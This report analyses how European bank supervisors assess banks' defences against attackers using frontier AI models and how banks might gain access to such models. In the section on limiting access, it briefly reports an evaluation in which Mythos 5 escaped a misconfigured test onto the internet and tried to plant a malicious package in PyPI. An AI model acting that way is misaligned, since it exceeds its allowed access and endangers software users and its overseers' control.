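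| Text | Legal form | Addressees | Deadline or number | Banks' access to Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US meeting, April | None | Heads of large banks | None published | Several large banks had it |
| MAS advisory, 17 April | Advisory | All financial institutions | None in Genesan's summary | None known; MAS noted the restriction |
| APRA letter, 30 April | Letter, no new requirements | All firms it supervises | None | Not disclosed; not mentioned |
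| ASIC letter, 8 May | Letter, "not new expectations" | Licensed firms and market participants | None | Not disclosed; not mentioned |
| UK joint statement, 15 May | Statement, no new expectations | Regulated firms and market infrastructures | None | Very few, mainly US-owned; not mentioned |
| CMORG guidance, 4 June | Industry guidance | Financial institutions | Repairs in days, sometimes hours | Very few, mainly US-owned |
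| MAS proposal, 10 June | Binding once final | Banks and most other financial firms | In force 12 months after publication; four hours' downtime a year | None known in May |

Singapore and Britain listed defences for banks that mostly could not use Mythos, so a supervisor can write such a list without waiting for access. A comparison with a list for banks that had the model would be useful, but in the spring the US authorities, whose banks had it first, held a meeting instead of publishing a list.

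Better evidence that access doesn't change the basic task comes from Britain and the euro area. Buch sent JPMorganChase's European units the same letter as banks that had never seen Mythos, and the British statement didn't distinguish between banks with and without access either. If access did change the task, the US-owned units should have received different instructions, such as a deadline for repairing whatever Mythos found. Warren's proposals also suggest that the task is the same, since she asked for better scanning, faster repairs and closer oversight of suppliers in a country whose largest banks had the model.

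This holds for measures such as segmentation, backups and an accurate inventory, but it is less certain for deadlines. None of the official texts specifies how many days a bank may take to install a critical patch, possibly because supervisors without access to the model did not know how fast attackers would be. Caution about fixed deadlines would explain it equally well. If the US authorities had published a figure after consulting banks with access, it would be easier to tell which explanation is right.

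The similarity of the texts is weak evidence that the measures work, because the authorities drew on each other. CMORG compiled its guidance from earlier commentary by industry and public bodies, and the ECB then listed that guidance as a reference. The FCA recommended a statement by the G7's cyber experts, while APRA and ASIC recommended one by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. If an early document overrated one defence, later ones could easily have repeated the mistake.

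The comparison also covers only a handful of cases, and they may not be typical. An authority that believed it could not set expectations without access to the models would probably have published nothing, so the comparison would leave it out.

Published texts are a poor guide to how strict each supervisor was. MAS called in the heads of major financial institutions, and nobody outside knows exactly what it asked of them. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) relied on six unnamed people for its October report that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. A British bank may have received a tighter deadline in a private meeting than any euro area bank got in writing. But only the ECB publicly asked every bank it wrote to for a plan by a fixed date, which gives it a common set of documents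 to check.

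## Judging whether a bank has met the expectations

An action plan records what a bank intends to do about attackers with frontier AI models. The ECB has to find out whether the bank carried out the plan and whether that made the bank harder to attack. The ECB cannot check this directly by running Mythos against the bank and seeing how far it gets, so it has to combine several indirect checks.

### What a supervisory team can learn from a plan

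The Joint Supervisory Team, which already knows the bank, reads the plan first. It can check that every measure has a budget, a responsible manager and a date, and that the plan addresses the weaknesses found in earlier inspections. It can also spot promises that contradict each other. If a bank plans to test three times as many patches but budgets for only one extra tester, the team can doubt the plan without knowing anything about Mythos.

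A bank can submit a good plan and remain as exposed as before. Suppose two banks each have 14 internet-facing systems that no longer receive patches. One submits 60 pages, sets up an AI threat committee and sends its board a monthly report, but by spring it still has all 14 systems. The other submits five pages and switches off 11 of the systems. A team that grades documents will prefer the 60-page plan, even though the other bank reduced its exposure. This mistake is easy to make because the documents arrive months before any results.

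Banks' plans may also be too optimistic. In 2026 the ECB ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk, in which banks started from a large loss and worked out which events could cause it. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* notes that some banks appeared overly optimistic about how their balance sheets would grow in a crisis, and that the ECB wanted realistic plans for limiting the damage. Banks have decades of data on loans and funding but almost none on attacks by frontier AI models, so their cyber plans are unlikely to be more realistic than their financial ones.

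### Comparing all the plans

The ECB promised to analyse the plans side by side, which can reveal problems that no single supervisory team would notice. Suppose 40 banks name the same security company to rebuild their systems after an attack, and the company has enough staff for three rebuilds at a time. Each plan looks sound by itself, but if an attacker hits ten of those banks in one week, seven will have to wait. Shared suppliers are a concern because outside providers played a part in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

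Comparing banks also identifies slow ones. If most banks patch critical internet-facing systems within five days and one takes 40, the ECB can ask that bank why. However, this measures banks only against each other. If every bank takes five days and attackers need only one, the comparison won't show that all the banks are exposed.

### Inspecting the systems

Inspectors can examine a bank's systems directly. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB's planned work under its 2026-28 priorities includes on-site inspections of how banks manage cybersecurity and suppliers under DORA. The ECB also planned targeted follow-up at banks that report material shortcomings, but this could miss a bank with a poor inventory, which may report few shortcomings because it has not found them.

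Inspectors cannot examine every machine at a large bank, so they take samples. They might pick 30 servers at random from records of network traffic and look each one up in the bank's inventory. They should not pick from the inventory, because a forgotten server will not be in it. If 10% of the servers are missing from the inventory, the chance that all 30 are listed is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the inspectors have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing server. If only 1% are missing, the chance that all 30 are listed is 74%.

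An inspection therefore usually catches widespread neglect but often misses the one neglected server that an attacker needs. This matters more when attackers have a frontier AI model, which can search many systems with little effort. Inspectors also see a system only as it is during their visit, so a bank that prepares may look better than usual.

### How a threat-led penetration test works

In a threat-led penetration test, outside specialists attack the bank's live systems without its security staff knowing. The rules are in DORA and in a technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2025/1190. The test runs roughly as follows:

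1. The authority in charge, normally the ECB for a significant institution, tells the bank to carry out a test. The bank appoints a small control team to manage it in secret.
2. The control team proposes which critical functions and systems to attack, and the authority approves the scope.
3. A threat intelligence company studies who might attack this particular bank and how, and proposes scenarios.
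4. The control team selects at least three scenarios, taking into account the views of the testers and of the authority's test managers. The authority approves the resulting threat report.
5. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them information or access, known as a "leg-up", so that they can try the next stage.
6. The control team tells the security staff about the test. Testers and staff each write a report, then go through the attack together to see which steps the staff missed.
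7. The bank plans its repairs, and the authority attests that the test followed the rules. The attestation is not a pass mark, and a bank can receive one after the testers have reached its payment system.

The bank chooses the scenarios from a list that an outside company has drawn up, and the authority must approve the choice. A bank might prefer scenarios it expects to withstand. The authority can object through its test managers and when it approves the report.

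The standard lets the bank base one scenario on a forward-looking and possibly fictional threat. This scenario suits an attacker with a frontier AI model, because the threat intelligence company does not need to show that such a group is already targeting the bank. The scenario could use the capabilities a supervisor has specified, such as producing a working exploit within a day of a patch's release.

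Of all the checks, this test comes closest to a real attack. Elderson said its purpose is to find out whether a bank can detect, respond to and recover from sophisticated attacks that mirror real threats. But it covers only the chosen scenarios and systems, and the testers, unlike criminals, must avoid causing serious damage. Tests are also usually three years apart, so a bank that finished one in March 2026, just before Mythos Preview appeared, might not face another until 2029. DORA lets the supervisor ask for more frequent tests, which would make sense for a bank with many exposed systems.

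### Can human testers stand in for Mythos?

If testers using generally available AI tools reach a bank's payment system, a supervisor should treat that as strong evidence that the bank is vulnerable, because an attacker with a better model could presumably reach it too. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the bank is safe, since that attacker might still succeed.

The leg-up removes part of the problem. Testers may be unable to find a zero-day that Mythos would find, but the control team can give them the access that such a flaw would provide. The test then measures whether the bank notices an intruder and confines them to one part of the network. Segmentation and monitoring should work however the intruder got in, so testers can examine them without the attacker's model.

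An AI attacker's speed is harder for testers to imitate. Suppose the testers need nine days to get from the first computer to the payment system. The bank notices them after two days and cuts them off six hours later, in time to protect the payment system. An AI attacker moving 20 times as fast would get there in less than 11 hours, more than a day before the bank noticed anything. The factor of 20 is invented, and a faster intruder would probably set off more alarms. But because speed could change the outcome, the assessor should ask for the times of each step as well as the result.

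Testers also cannot easily reproduce the scale of a large automated attack. In 12 weeks, a team of six may try a few dozen attack routes, while a criminal with enough computing power could run hundreds of agents at once against the bank and its suppliers. Available models let testers try more routes than they could by hand, and a testing company with Anthropic's approval could use a version of Mythos. No test on live systems can safely include everything such an attack would do, so supervisors need exercises that assume the attack has succeeded.

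### Stress tests and exercises

The ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test assessed how banks would respond to and recover from a successful cyberattack. Banks had to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that the attack had severely damaged the databases of their core systems. Because the scenario did not depend on how the attacker got in, it remains useful for attacks using AI models that did not exist in 2024.

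All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and supplied documents. The ECB also required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery test and visited them on site. For the other 81, it relied mainly on what the banks wrote. Forvis Mazars' *ECB Strategic priorities 2025-2027* lists business continuity, incident planning, backup security and the management of outside providers as the areas that needed improvement.

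A bank that restored its systems in the test has shown that it can survive damaged data, but not that it can keep an attacker out or stop criminals from copying customers' records. The scenario damaged each bank's own databases, whereas a model that attacks shared software might disable several banks and their common cloud provider on the same day. A repeat of the test could include such a simultaneous failure.

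The ECB could also use the method of its geopolitical test, giving banks an outcome instead of an attack and asking what could cause it. For example, a bank might have to explain what could stop all its payments for two days. If misuse of one administrator's account could do it, the bank has found a weakness without knowing anything about the attacker's software.

Supervisors also have to rehearse, because banks will need supervisors who can still function if an AI attacker hits many banks at once. Elderson said in a note to his June speech that the ECB and national supervisors had been running simulations of large cyber incidents since 2023. They practised detecting and escalating a crisis, sharing information and coordinating, possibly while their own systems were also under attack. These exercises do not test any bank's defences.

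### Why old findings are the firmest ground

Whatever its view of Mythos, the ECB can insist that a bank repair a weakness it has known about since 2024. Suppose the 2024 stress test found that a bank kept its backups on the same network as its main systems. An intruder could encrypt both, whether they used a frontier AI model or a stolen password. The bank could not easily claim that it needed more than two years to move the backups.

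Banks had addressed almost three-quarters of the stress test's findings by June 2026, which is real progress, but that figure doesn't account for how serious each finding is. If a bank closes nine findings about missing documents and leaves open one about its backups, it has addressed 90% of them but may still be unable to recover. A supervisor would learn more from each bank's open findings, starting with the oldest serious one.

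Some findings stay open for good reasons. Replacing a core banking system can take years, and rushing the work could cause the outage it is supposed to prevent. The supervisor can ask what the bank has done in the meantime to reduce the risk, such as cutting the old system's connections. A bank that has neither fixed the weakness nor reduced the risk has a much weaker justification for leaving the finding open.

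The ECB's annual assessment, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, suggests that such weaknesses are common. The 2026 round covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). Walker reported for the trade publication Risk.net that 92% of them had cyber and technology deficiencies, which would be about 99 banks. An Austrian news agency report published the day before, trend.at's *EZB* (2026), gives ECB results but not that percentage. The figure fits the ECB's earlier findings, though. After the previous assessment, the ECB (2025) told banks to do more to fix known weaknesses in cyber resilience and supplier arrangements.

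According to results reported by trend.at, the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks in 2026, which are instructions to fix a problem rather than hold more capital. Only 12% of the measures concerned operational risk, the category that includes cyberattacks, while 33% concerned credit risk and 24% internal governance. The number of new measures fell by about half from the year before.

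This is consistent with the 92%, because many deficiencies may be minor and a bank may already be working through measures from earlier years. The ECB also said it was giving priority to material weaknesses, so fewer measures could mean better-chosen ones. But with so many deficiencies and so few new operational risk measures, it is more important that banks finish the old ones. trend.at reports that the ECB promised to follow up serious, lasting deficiencies promptly and to use enforcement measures if banks do not fix them.

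### Where the review of the October plans stands

On 7 December, Buch said the ECB was still assessing the banks' plans and would share its findings with them, according to EconoTimes. The ECB may tell some banks to do more.

No bank is publicly known to have faced a formal measure over its AI action plan. This is weak evidence that the plans were good, because the ECB usually keeps its instructions to individual banks confidential. The measures on the 78 banks are unlikely to reflect the plans, since the ECB published the results only 19 days after the plans were due. The first sign of a tougher approach might be a penalty announced years later, as happened with climate risk.

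The ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) with the assessment results on 19 November. In the headline of its press release, the ECB (2026) named banks' financial and operational resilience as the focus of the new priorities. The earlier priorities already included operational resilience, so this mainly confirms that cyber defence will remain part of the ECB's work as the plans become projects. The priorities create no duties for banks. PwC Legal explains that supervisors translate them into a yearly examination programme for each bank, so a bank will notice them mostly through its inspections and reviews in 2027.

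Those examinations would be most useful for checking whether banks kept specific promises. For example, if a bank wrote in October that it would isolate its payment servers by March, an inspector can try to connect to one in April.

### Judging a bank after a break-in

Eventually, an attacker will probably break into a bank that submitted and carried out a sensible plan. Elderson quoted the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, as telling banks to "assume that disruptions will occur". He also said that the new models may be effective against defences once considered state of the art. A supervisor who accepts both points cannot treat every successful attack as proof of negligence.

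A break-in is still evidence that a bank is careless. Suppose 80 of 100 banks are well run and each has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year, while the other 20 are careless and each has a 20% chance. On average, four banks in each group will suffer a break-in. A supervisor who learns only that an attacker got into a bank should therefore raise the estimated chance that it is careless from 20% to 50%. That justifies an inspection, but a fine would be wrong half the time. A clean record is even weaker evidence that a bank is well run, because on average 16 of the 20 careless banks will get through the year without a serious break-in.

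People find it hard to reason this way once they know the outcome. In a 1995 experiment, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged the risk beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who knew the flood had happened found the decision not to take precautions negligent. A procedure meant to counter this bias made no significant difference.

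AI models could make hindsight bias worse. By the time investigators examine a break-in, they may have a newer model that takes only minutes to find the flaw the attacker used. The flaw will then look obvious, although the bank may have had no tool that could find it. Investigators can correct for this by testing the old code with a model that was available to the bank before the attack. If that model also finds the flaw quickly, the bank should explain why it did not look.

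Supervisors need records that the bank made before anyone knew the outcome, because good intentions do not remove hindsight bias. Suppose a bank left an internal archive unpatched for three weeks because its staff were repairing the online banking system, and it recorded that reason at the time. If an attacker later enters through the archive, the supervisor can ask whether the order of repairs was reasonable when the bank chose it. The bank deserves less sympathy if inspectors had flagged the archive in 2023 and the bank had still not fixed the problem. A written reason shows the supervisor what the bank knew and which alternatives it considered, though it does not justify a bad decision.

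### Evidence an assessor could ask for

A short list of evidence can cover much of this without access to the attacker's model. The assessor should choose the samples, and compare the position on 7 July 2026, when the ECB sent its letter, with the position now:

- **Exposure:** every internet-facing system on both dates, with the reason for keeping any that no longer receives patches.
- **Patching:** the installation records for ten critical patches, including at least three that the bank installed late.
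- **Old findings:** every open finding from the stress test, inspections and penetration tests, with its original deadline and any temporary protection.
- **Detection:** the times at which testers entered, staff noticed and staff cut them off in the latest penetration test.
- **Recovery:** the log of the last full restoration of the payment system from a separate backup, including anything that failed.
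- **Choices:** dated records of the risks the bank decided to leave open, and what it knew when it decided.
- **Resources:** staff and money actually moved to security work since July, and the projects that lost them.

The last item is hard to fake. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that HSBC would pause non-mandatory system changes for a cybersecurity push. An assessor could check the bank's change records to see whether such a pause happened.

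The number of attacks a bank has reported is much less useful. Elderson noted that cyber incident reports to the ECB rose sharply until the end of 2024, but that DORA then changed the reporting thresholds and the ECB now receives fewer. A bank whose reported incidents fell in 2025 may have improved its defences, or it may have had the same number of attacks and no longer had to report them all.

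## Getting access for banks and supervisors

Even when banks are told to act without Mythos, public authorities still have to decide what to do about the missing access. In a warning dated 25 June and published in the EU's Official Journal on 16 July, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026) called for measures to secure "adequate and proportionate access for the Union and its Member States" to new frontier AI models. The board also cited the ECB's request for action plans as an example of work already under way, so it evidently saw no conflict between seeking access and telling banks to act without it. Banks must protect their customers with the tools they can get, but those without Mythos are still more exposed than they need to be, and authorities should try to reduce that risk.

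The warning is not binding and, unlike a formal recommendation from the board, does not require authorities to act or explain why they have not. It also does not specify who should negotiate with developers, or by when.

### Three asymmetries

The board described three asymmetries, or imbalances, that frontier AI models alter. Access would help with some much more than others.

Jurisdictions are unequal because the leading developers are outside the EU. Access reduces this imbalance directly, but only if it reaches the whole EU. When developers first extended their programmes to EU institutions, some member states got no access, according to the ESRB's background note. The ESRB warned that giving access to only some countries or types of institution would fragment the single market in finance. If a bank in Madrid could scan its systems with Mythos and a competitor in Lisbon could not, large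 depositors might move their money for a reason that neither bank controls.

Attackers also gain more from the models than defenders do, at least for the next few years. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a bank has to test fixes, wait for suppliers and keep its services running. Access to the models helps a bank find flaws sooner but does not shorten the testing or the wait for suppliers.

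Well-funded firms cope better than poorly funded ones, and access could widen this gap. A bank with 200 security engineers can work through a long list of flaws, whereas a savings bank with six IT staff may learn about flaws it cannot fix. This matters to large banks too, because the board warned that the weakest link may affect the stability of the whole system. Giving Mythos to only the ten biggest euro area banks would help them catch up with New York banks but leave smaller European banks further behind.

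The ECB has put less public emphasis on access. On the day of the board's warning, Buch (2026) answered a question from Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament, about the risks of advanced AI to financial stability. She listed guidance for banks, an industry event in May and support for international work on AI governance. She also encouraged banks to rehearse an AI-driven attack scenario prepared under the EU's framework for coordinating responses to systemic cyber incidents. She did not mention obtaining models for banks. The ECB cannot order a developer to supply one, but the banks' October plans give it evidence that nobody else has. It could count the banks whose plans name a task they cannot do with available models, and give the total to the people negotiating with developers.

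### Five routes to the model or its findings

| Route | Who decides | What a bank gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The developer and the US government | A search of its own code and settings | Either can refuse or withdraw it |
| A public agency with access | The developer, then the agency | Advice and warnings about common software | The bank's own systems remain unsearched |
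| Shared scanning | Whoever owns or maintains the software | Repairs to programs that many banks use | A stolen report exposes every user |
| Warnings from firms with access | Those firms | Patterns and early warnings | The firms choose what to share, and when |
| A European model | Its developer and funders | A tool that a US order is less likely to cut off | It is not ready and may be weaker |

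Direct access helps a bank most, but negotiations for it were slow. In April an unnamed Reuters source said the process for European banks included checks to ensure a secure rollout, according to Cyprus Mail. TNW's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* reported that European Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis confirmed talks with Anthropic on 4 May about testing companies and banks for the kinds of flaws Mythos finds. Such testing might have been easier to agree on than access to the model, because Anthropic could run the model and give each bank only its test results.

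A bank can also turn to another developer. According to Payment Expert (2026), George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission after Anthropic restricted Mythos. OpenAI then offered GPT-5.5 to dozens of EU organisations. A second American supplier protects a bank against one company's refusal but not against a US export order. A downloaded Chinese model would avoid both problems. However, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that regulators were asking banks about Chinese-built models, so a bank that uses one should expect to explain how it secured the model.

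ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the main example of access through a public body. It obtained Mythos 5 in September, but BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) noted that it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September. ENISA can still warn software makers about flaws and advise banks on which defences work.

ENISA could give the ECB evidence it has lacked for setting patching deadlines. If ENISA's terms of access allow exploit writing, it could take ten recent patches for software common in euro area banks and measure how long Mythos 5 takes to exploit the flaw each one fixes. The measurements would come from a body that does not sell the model, and no bank would have to reveal anything about its own systems.

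Shared scanning suits software that many banks use. Suppose 300 savings banks run the same accounting program, and searching its code and confirming the findings costs €600,000. If they split the cost evenly, each bank would pay €2,000. The supplier owns the code, so it has to agree, but it may not need special access. Anthropic's Claude Security product already scans code that a customer owns, so the supplier could order the scan itself. A shared scan would not find mistakes in how each bank has set up the program.

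The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a pilot campaign for open-source software, which ENISA is due to launch in the last quarter of 2026. ENISA will list the components that matter most to critical infrastructure and match their maintainers with sponsors, who can lend staff, AI models or tools. A bank could be a sponsor. The Commission cited figures from Black Duck, which sells software-scanning tools, indicating that 98% of codebases contain open-source components and that around 80% of codebases in critical industries have a high- or critical-risk vulnerability. The campaign is voluntary, so a component that nobody wants to sponsor may get no help.

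Warnings from firms with access are the easiest to arrange. TNW reported in May that Glasswing partners are allowed to share their findings outside the programme. But a US bank has little commercial reason to help a competitor, and its lawyers may object to describing weaknesses it has not finished fixing. DORA does not require it to share anything. Vendors have a stronger incentive to give warnings because customers expect them to repair their products. However, a warning that arrives with the patch gives a bank no head start on attackers.

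A European model would reduce the dependence on Washington. The Next Web reported that Mistral was discussing a vulnerability-finding model with European banks, that the model had no confirmed release date, and that neither Mistral nor BNP Paribas commented when Bloomberg reported the bank's part in the project. The Commission is also giving computing time to a consortium building an open-source frontier model in all 24 EU languages. Criminals could download that model too, so if it became as good as Mythos at finding flaws, a European developer would face the same choice about restricting access that Anthropic did.

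Cost is the larger obstacle. The European Commission estimated that European frontier AI needs hundreds of billions of euros, which public money can only partly cover. Its research and digital programmes are providing about €200 million, a thousandth of €200 billion, for the narrower purpose of AI-based cybersecurity and the security of AI itself. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe's dependency lies mainly in the infrastructure that models rely on, according to Euronews (2026). A bank using a French model on an American company's cloud would still be exposed to decisions made in the United States.

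### The Commission's access blueprint

The Commission published its action plan on 7 July, the day Buch wrote to the banks. It complained that "provider-specific and often non-European decisions" increasingly determine who gets the models, under criteria that developers often do not explain. Its main remedy is a European Blueprint for structured access, which the Commission and ENISA are to write by the end of 2026.

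The action plan sets out what the blueprint should contain:

- criteria for granting access to different kinds of organisation, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers;
- security conditions that each recipient must meet;
- a common mechanism through which eligible organisations can get access, and developers can tell the EU early about planned access programmes;
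- ways for organisations with access to share what they learn;
- measures for when a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access.

EU cybersecurity law treats banking as a highly critical sector, so banks should qualify as operators of critical infrastructure. But the outline does not rank the groups. If a developer offered 20 places, the Commission would have to decide whether a payment system, a hospital or an electricity grid should come first, and whether to give a place to one large bank or to a supplier that serves 300 small ones. The supplier would often be the better choice, because its repairs reach customers who could not use the model themselves.

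The blueprint will be guidance and will not bind developers. According to The Record, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the action plan. Developers might still follow the blueprint, because a common list of vetted European applicants would save them work. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states, which could help small banks if the purchase covered them.

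As of early December, the European Commission does not appear to have published the blueprint, which is due by 31 December. An August version of the Commission's page described it as work still to come. Banks therefore had to submit their October plans before knowing what help the EU would offer.

The action plan also promised a secure testing platform in the same quarter for critical sectors, including finance. ENISA and the Commission's research centre will provide the secure test environment, but participants must arrange their own access to models and pay their own costs. A bank could use the platform to test an open-source model on a simulated payment system, but it could test Mythos there only if Anthropic had already approved the bank's access.

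### Can EU law compel a developer to share?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks (including misuse for cyberattacks), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

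Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. These powers could give EU authorities more information about Mythos or make it less available, but none of them lets the Commission order Anthropic to supply it to a bank.

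The Act may even support Anthropic's restrictions. The code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, as the European Commission acknowledged in a footnote to its action plan. A developer that limits its model to 200 vetted organisations can therefore argue that it is doing what the Act requires.

The ESRB nevertheless thought that the interpretation and enforcement of the Act offered "possible avenues" for dealing with some of its concerns, but it did not describe them. One argument could be that a developer has not reduced the risk properly if it leaves Europe's defenders without the model. That argument is weak while the model stays restricted, because the restriction also keeps it from most criminals. It becomes stronger when the developer plans a general release. The Commission could then plausibly ask the developer to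 give critical European organisations a few weeks' head start, to reduce the harm the release might do.

Pushing harder for access could leave banks worse off. The Act covers foreign developers once they place a model on the EU market or people in the EU use its output. A developer that considered the duties too heavy could keep its next model out of Europe.

ENISA appears to have gained access to Mythos 5 through negotiation, so its access does not prove that the AI Act can compel a developer to share a model. The Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express. BDM linked the access to Article 55 of the Act, but Article 55 lists developers' duties and gives ENISA no right to a model.

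US law is much more effective at cutting off access. In June, a single export-control order stopped every customer from using Mythos 5. The US government has since lifted the order. The ESRB compared such controls with those on advanced semiconductors and with past limits on exporting encryption. It warned that governments might permanently classify frontier AI models as dual-use technology, or use access to them for coercion. If the EU demanded access and the US forbade it, an American company would almost certainly obey the US, because breaking US export controls can be a crime.

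The EU could threaten to shut the developer out of its market, but carrying out the threat would also take the model away from any European bank that had it. An agreement with the US government would protect access better than a fine on the developer. Without such an agreement, a bank can prepare for losing access by storing its findings where it can still read them and testing a second model.

### The case for keeping the circle small

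Every additional user is another possible source of a leak, so the total risk rises quickly even when each user is fairly careful. As an invented example, if each organisation with access has a 0.5% chance per year of letting a criminal use the model, perhaps through a stolen login, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 22% with 50 organisations. With 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its June expansion, it is about 63%.

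Legitimate users can also lose control of the model by accident. BDM reported on an evaluation, published by Anthropic in September, in which a misconfigured test let Mythos 5 reach the open internet. The model tried to place a malicious package in PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install software. If specialists can misconfigure a test in this way, a bank using the model for the first time could make a similar mistake.

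Some bankers accepted the restriction. In April Christian Sewing of Deutsche Bank said that "it's right that access is limited for now", according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. His bank stood to gain from wider access, so the remark is more persuasive than it would be from Anthropic. Azhar and colleagues reported that Joachim Nagel, the Bundesbank's president, also worried about misuse but saw it as one reason to give all institutions the model.

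Another objection is that a scan helps a bank only if it can fix the flaws found. If a bank can repair 50 flaws a week and receives a list of 5,000, it will need almost two years to finish, even if nobody finds any more. In the meantime, a thief who copied the list could use it to break into the bank without needing Mythos. The Commission plans a competition for AI tools that help repair flaws, because finding them is getting faster than fixing them.

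These objections justified limiting access to a small group in April, when software makers needed time to fix widely used programs, but they are weaker now. The European Systemic Risk Board expected attackers to get comparable models eventually through leaks, theft, independent development or open release, and by August downloadable Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler tests. Keeping Mythos from banks does not stop criminals from using those models, and as they improve, restricting access prevents less misuse while still depriving defenders of a useful tool.

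The leak calculation also treats every failure as equally bad. Banks use the model through its vendor and do not hold a copy, so a criminal with a bank's login could do harm only until the vendor noticed and closed the account. A criminal who stole the model itself from Anthropic could keep using it indefinitely. Adding banks raises the risk of a stolen login much more than the risk of a stolen model. Developers can further limit the harm from a stolen login by letting a bank see findings but not exploits, restricting the number of users and recording what they do.

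The large number of findings is a good reason to scan in stages. A bank could start with the login page of its online banking, fix what it finds and then move on to the payment system. The flaws exist whether or not the bank looks for them, and a bank that knows of 5,000 can at least start with the worst. For small banks that cannot repair much themselves, access for their suppliers is more useful than access of their own.

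### What a supervisor could ask once a bank has access

A bank that gains access can no longer plead impossibility for the tasks that this access makes possible. The supervisor's demands should therefore match what the bank has received. Anthropic's verification tiers offer a practical scale:

| What the bank can use | What a supervisor could fairly ask |
|---|---|
| Claude Security scans | Scan the bank's own critical code, confirm the findings and repair the most dangerous first |
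| Defense Access | Also check which flaws suspected from other sources are real, and use the model when investigating incidents |
| Red Team Access | Also run authorised test attacks on a copy of an important system and check that repairs stop them |

The supervisor would still need a legal basis to make any of this binding, and should give the bank time to train staff and set up a safe environment. If a bank gets access in January, a first scan of its payment code by the end of June might be a reasonable target. If the bank decides not to use the model, the supervisor can ask what the bank does instead and how well that works.

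A bank that gets access also has a duty to use the model carefully. A supervisor could ask the bank to name the people who may use the model, log their requests, run it where it cannot reach the internet or live systems, and protect the findings as closely as its passwords. When the bank finds a flaw in software that others use, it should tell the maker privately and promptly, because the same flaw may expose hundreds of other banks.

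Some demands would remain unfair even if a bank had access. Access does not speed up a supplier's repairs, and finding a flaw in the first month does not prove that the bank was negligent the year before. A supervisor also should not raise the standard for every bank just because a few have the model.

Supervisors must also be careful how they interpret the number of flaws that banks report. Suppose one bank scans its code and reports 300 flaws, while another with the same access scans nothing and reports none. If the first gets a worse assessment, other banks will learn not to scan. The supervisor should judge the first bank on how it handles the 300 flaws, and ask the second why it has not started scanning.
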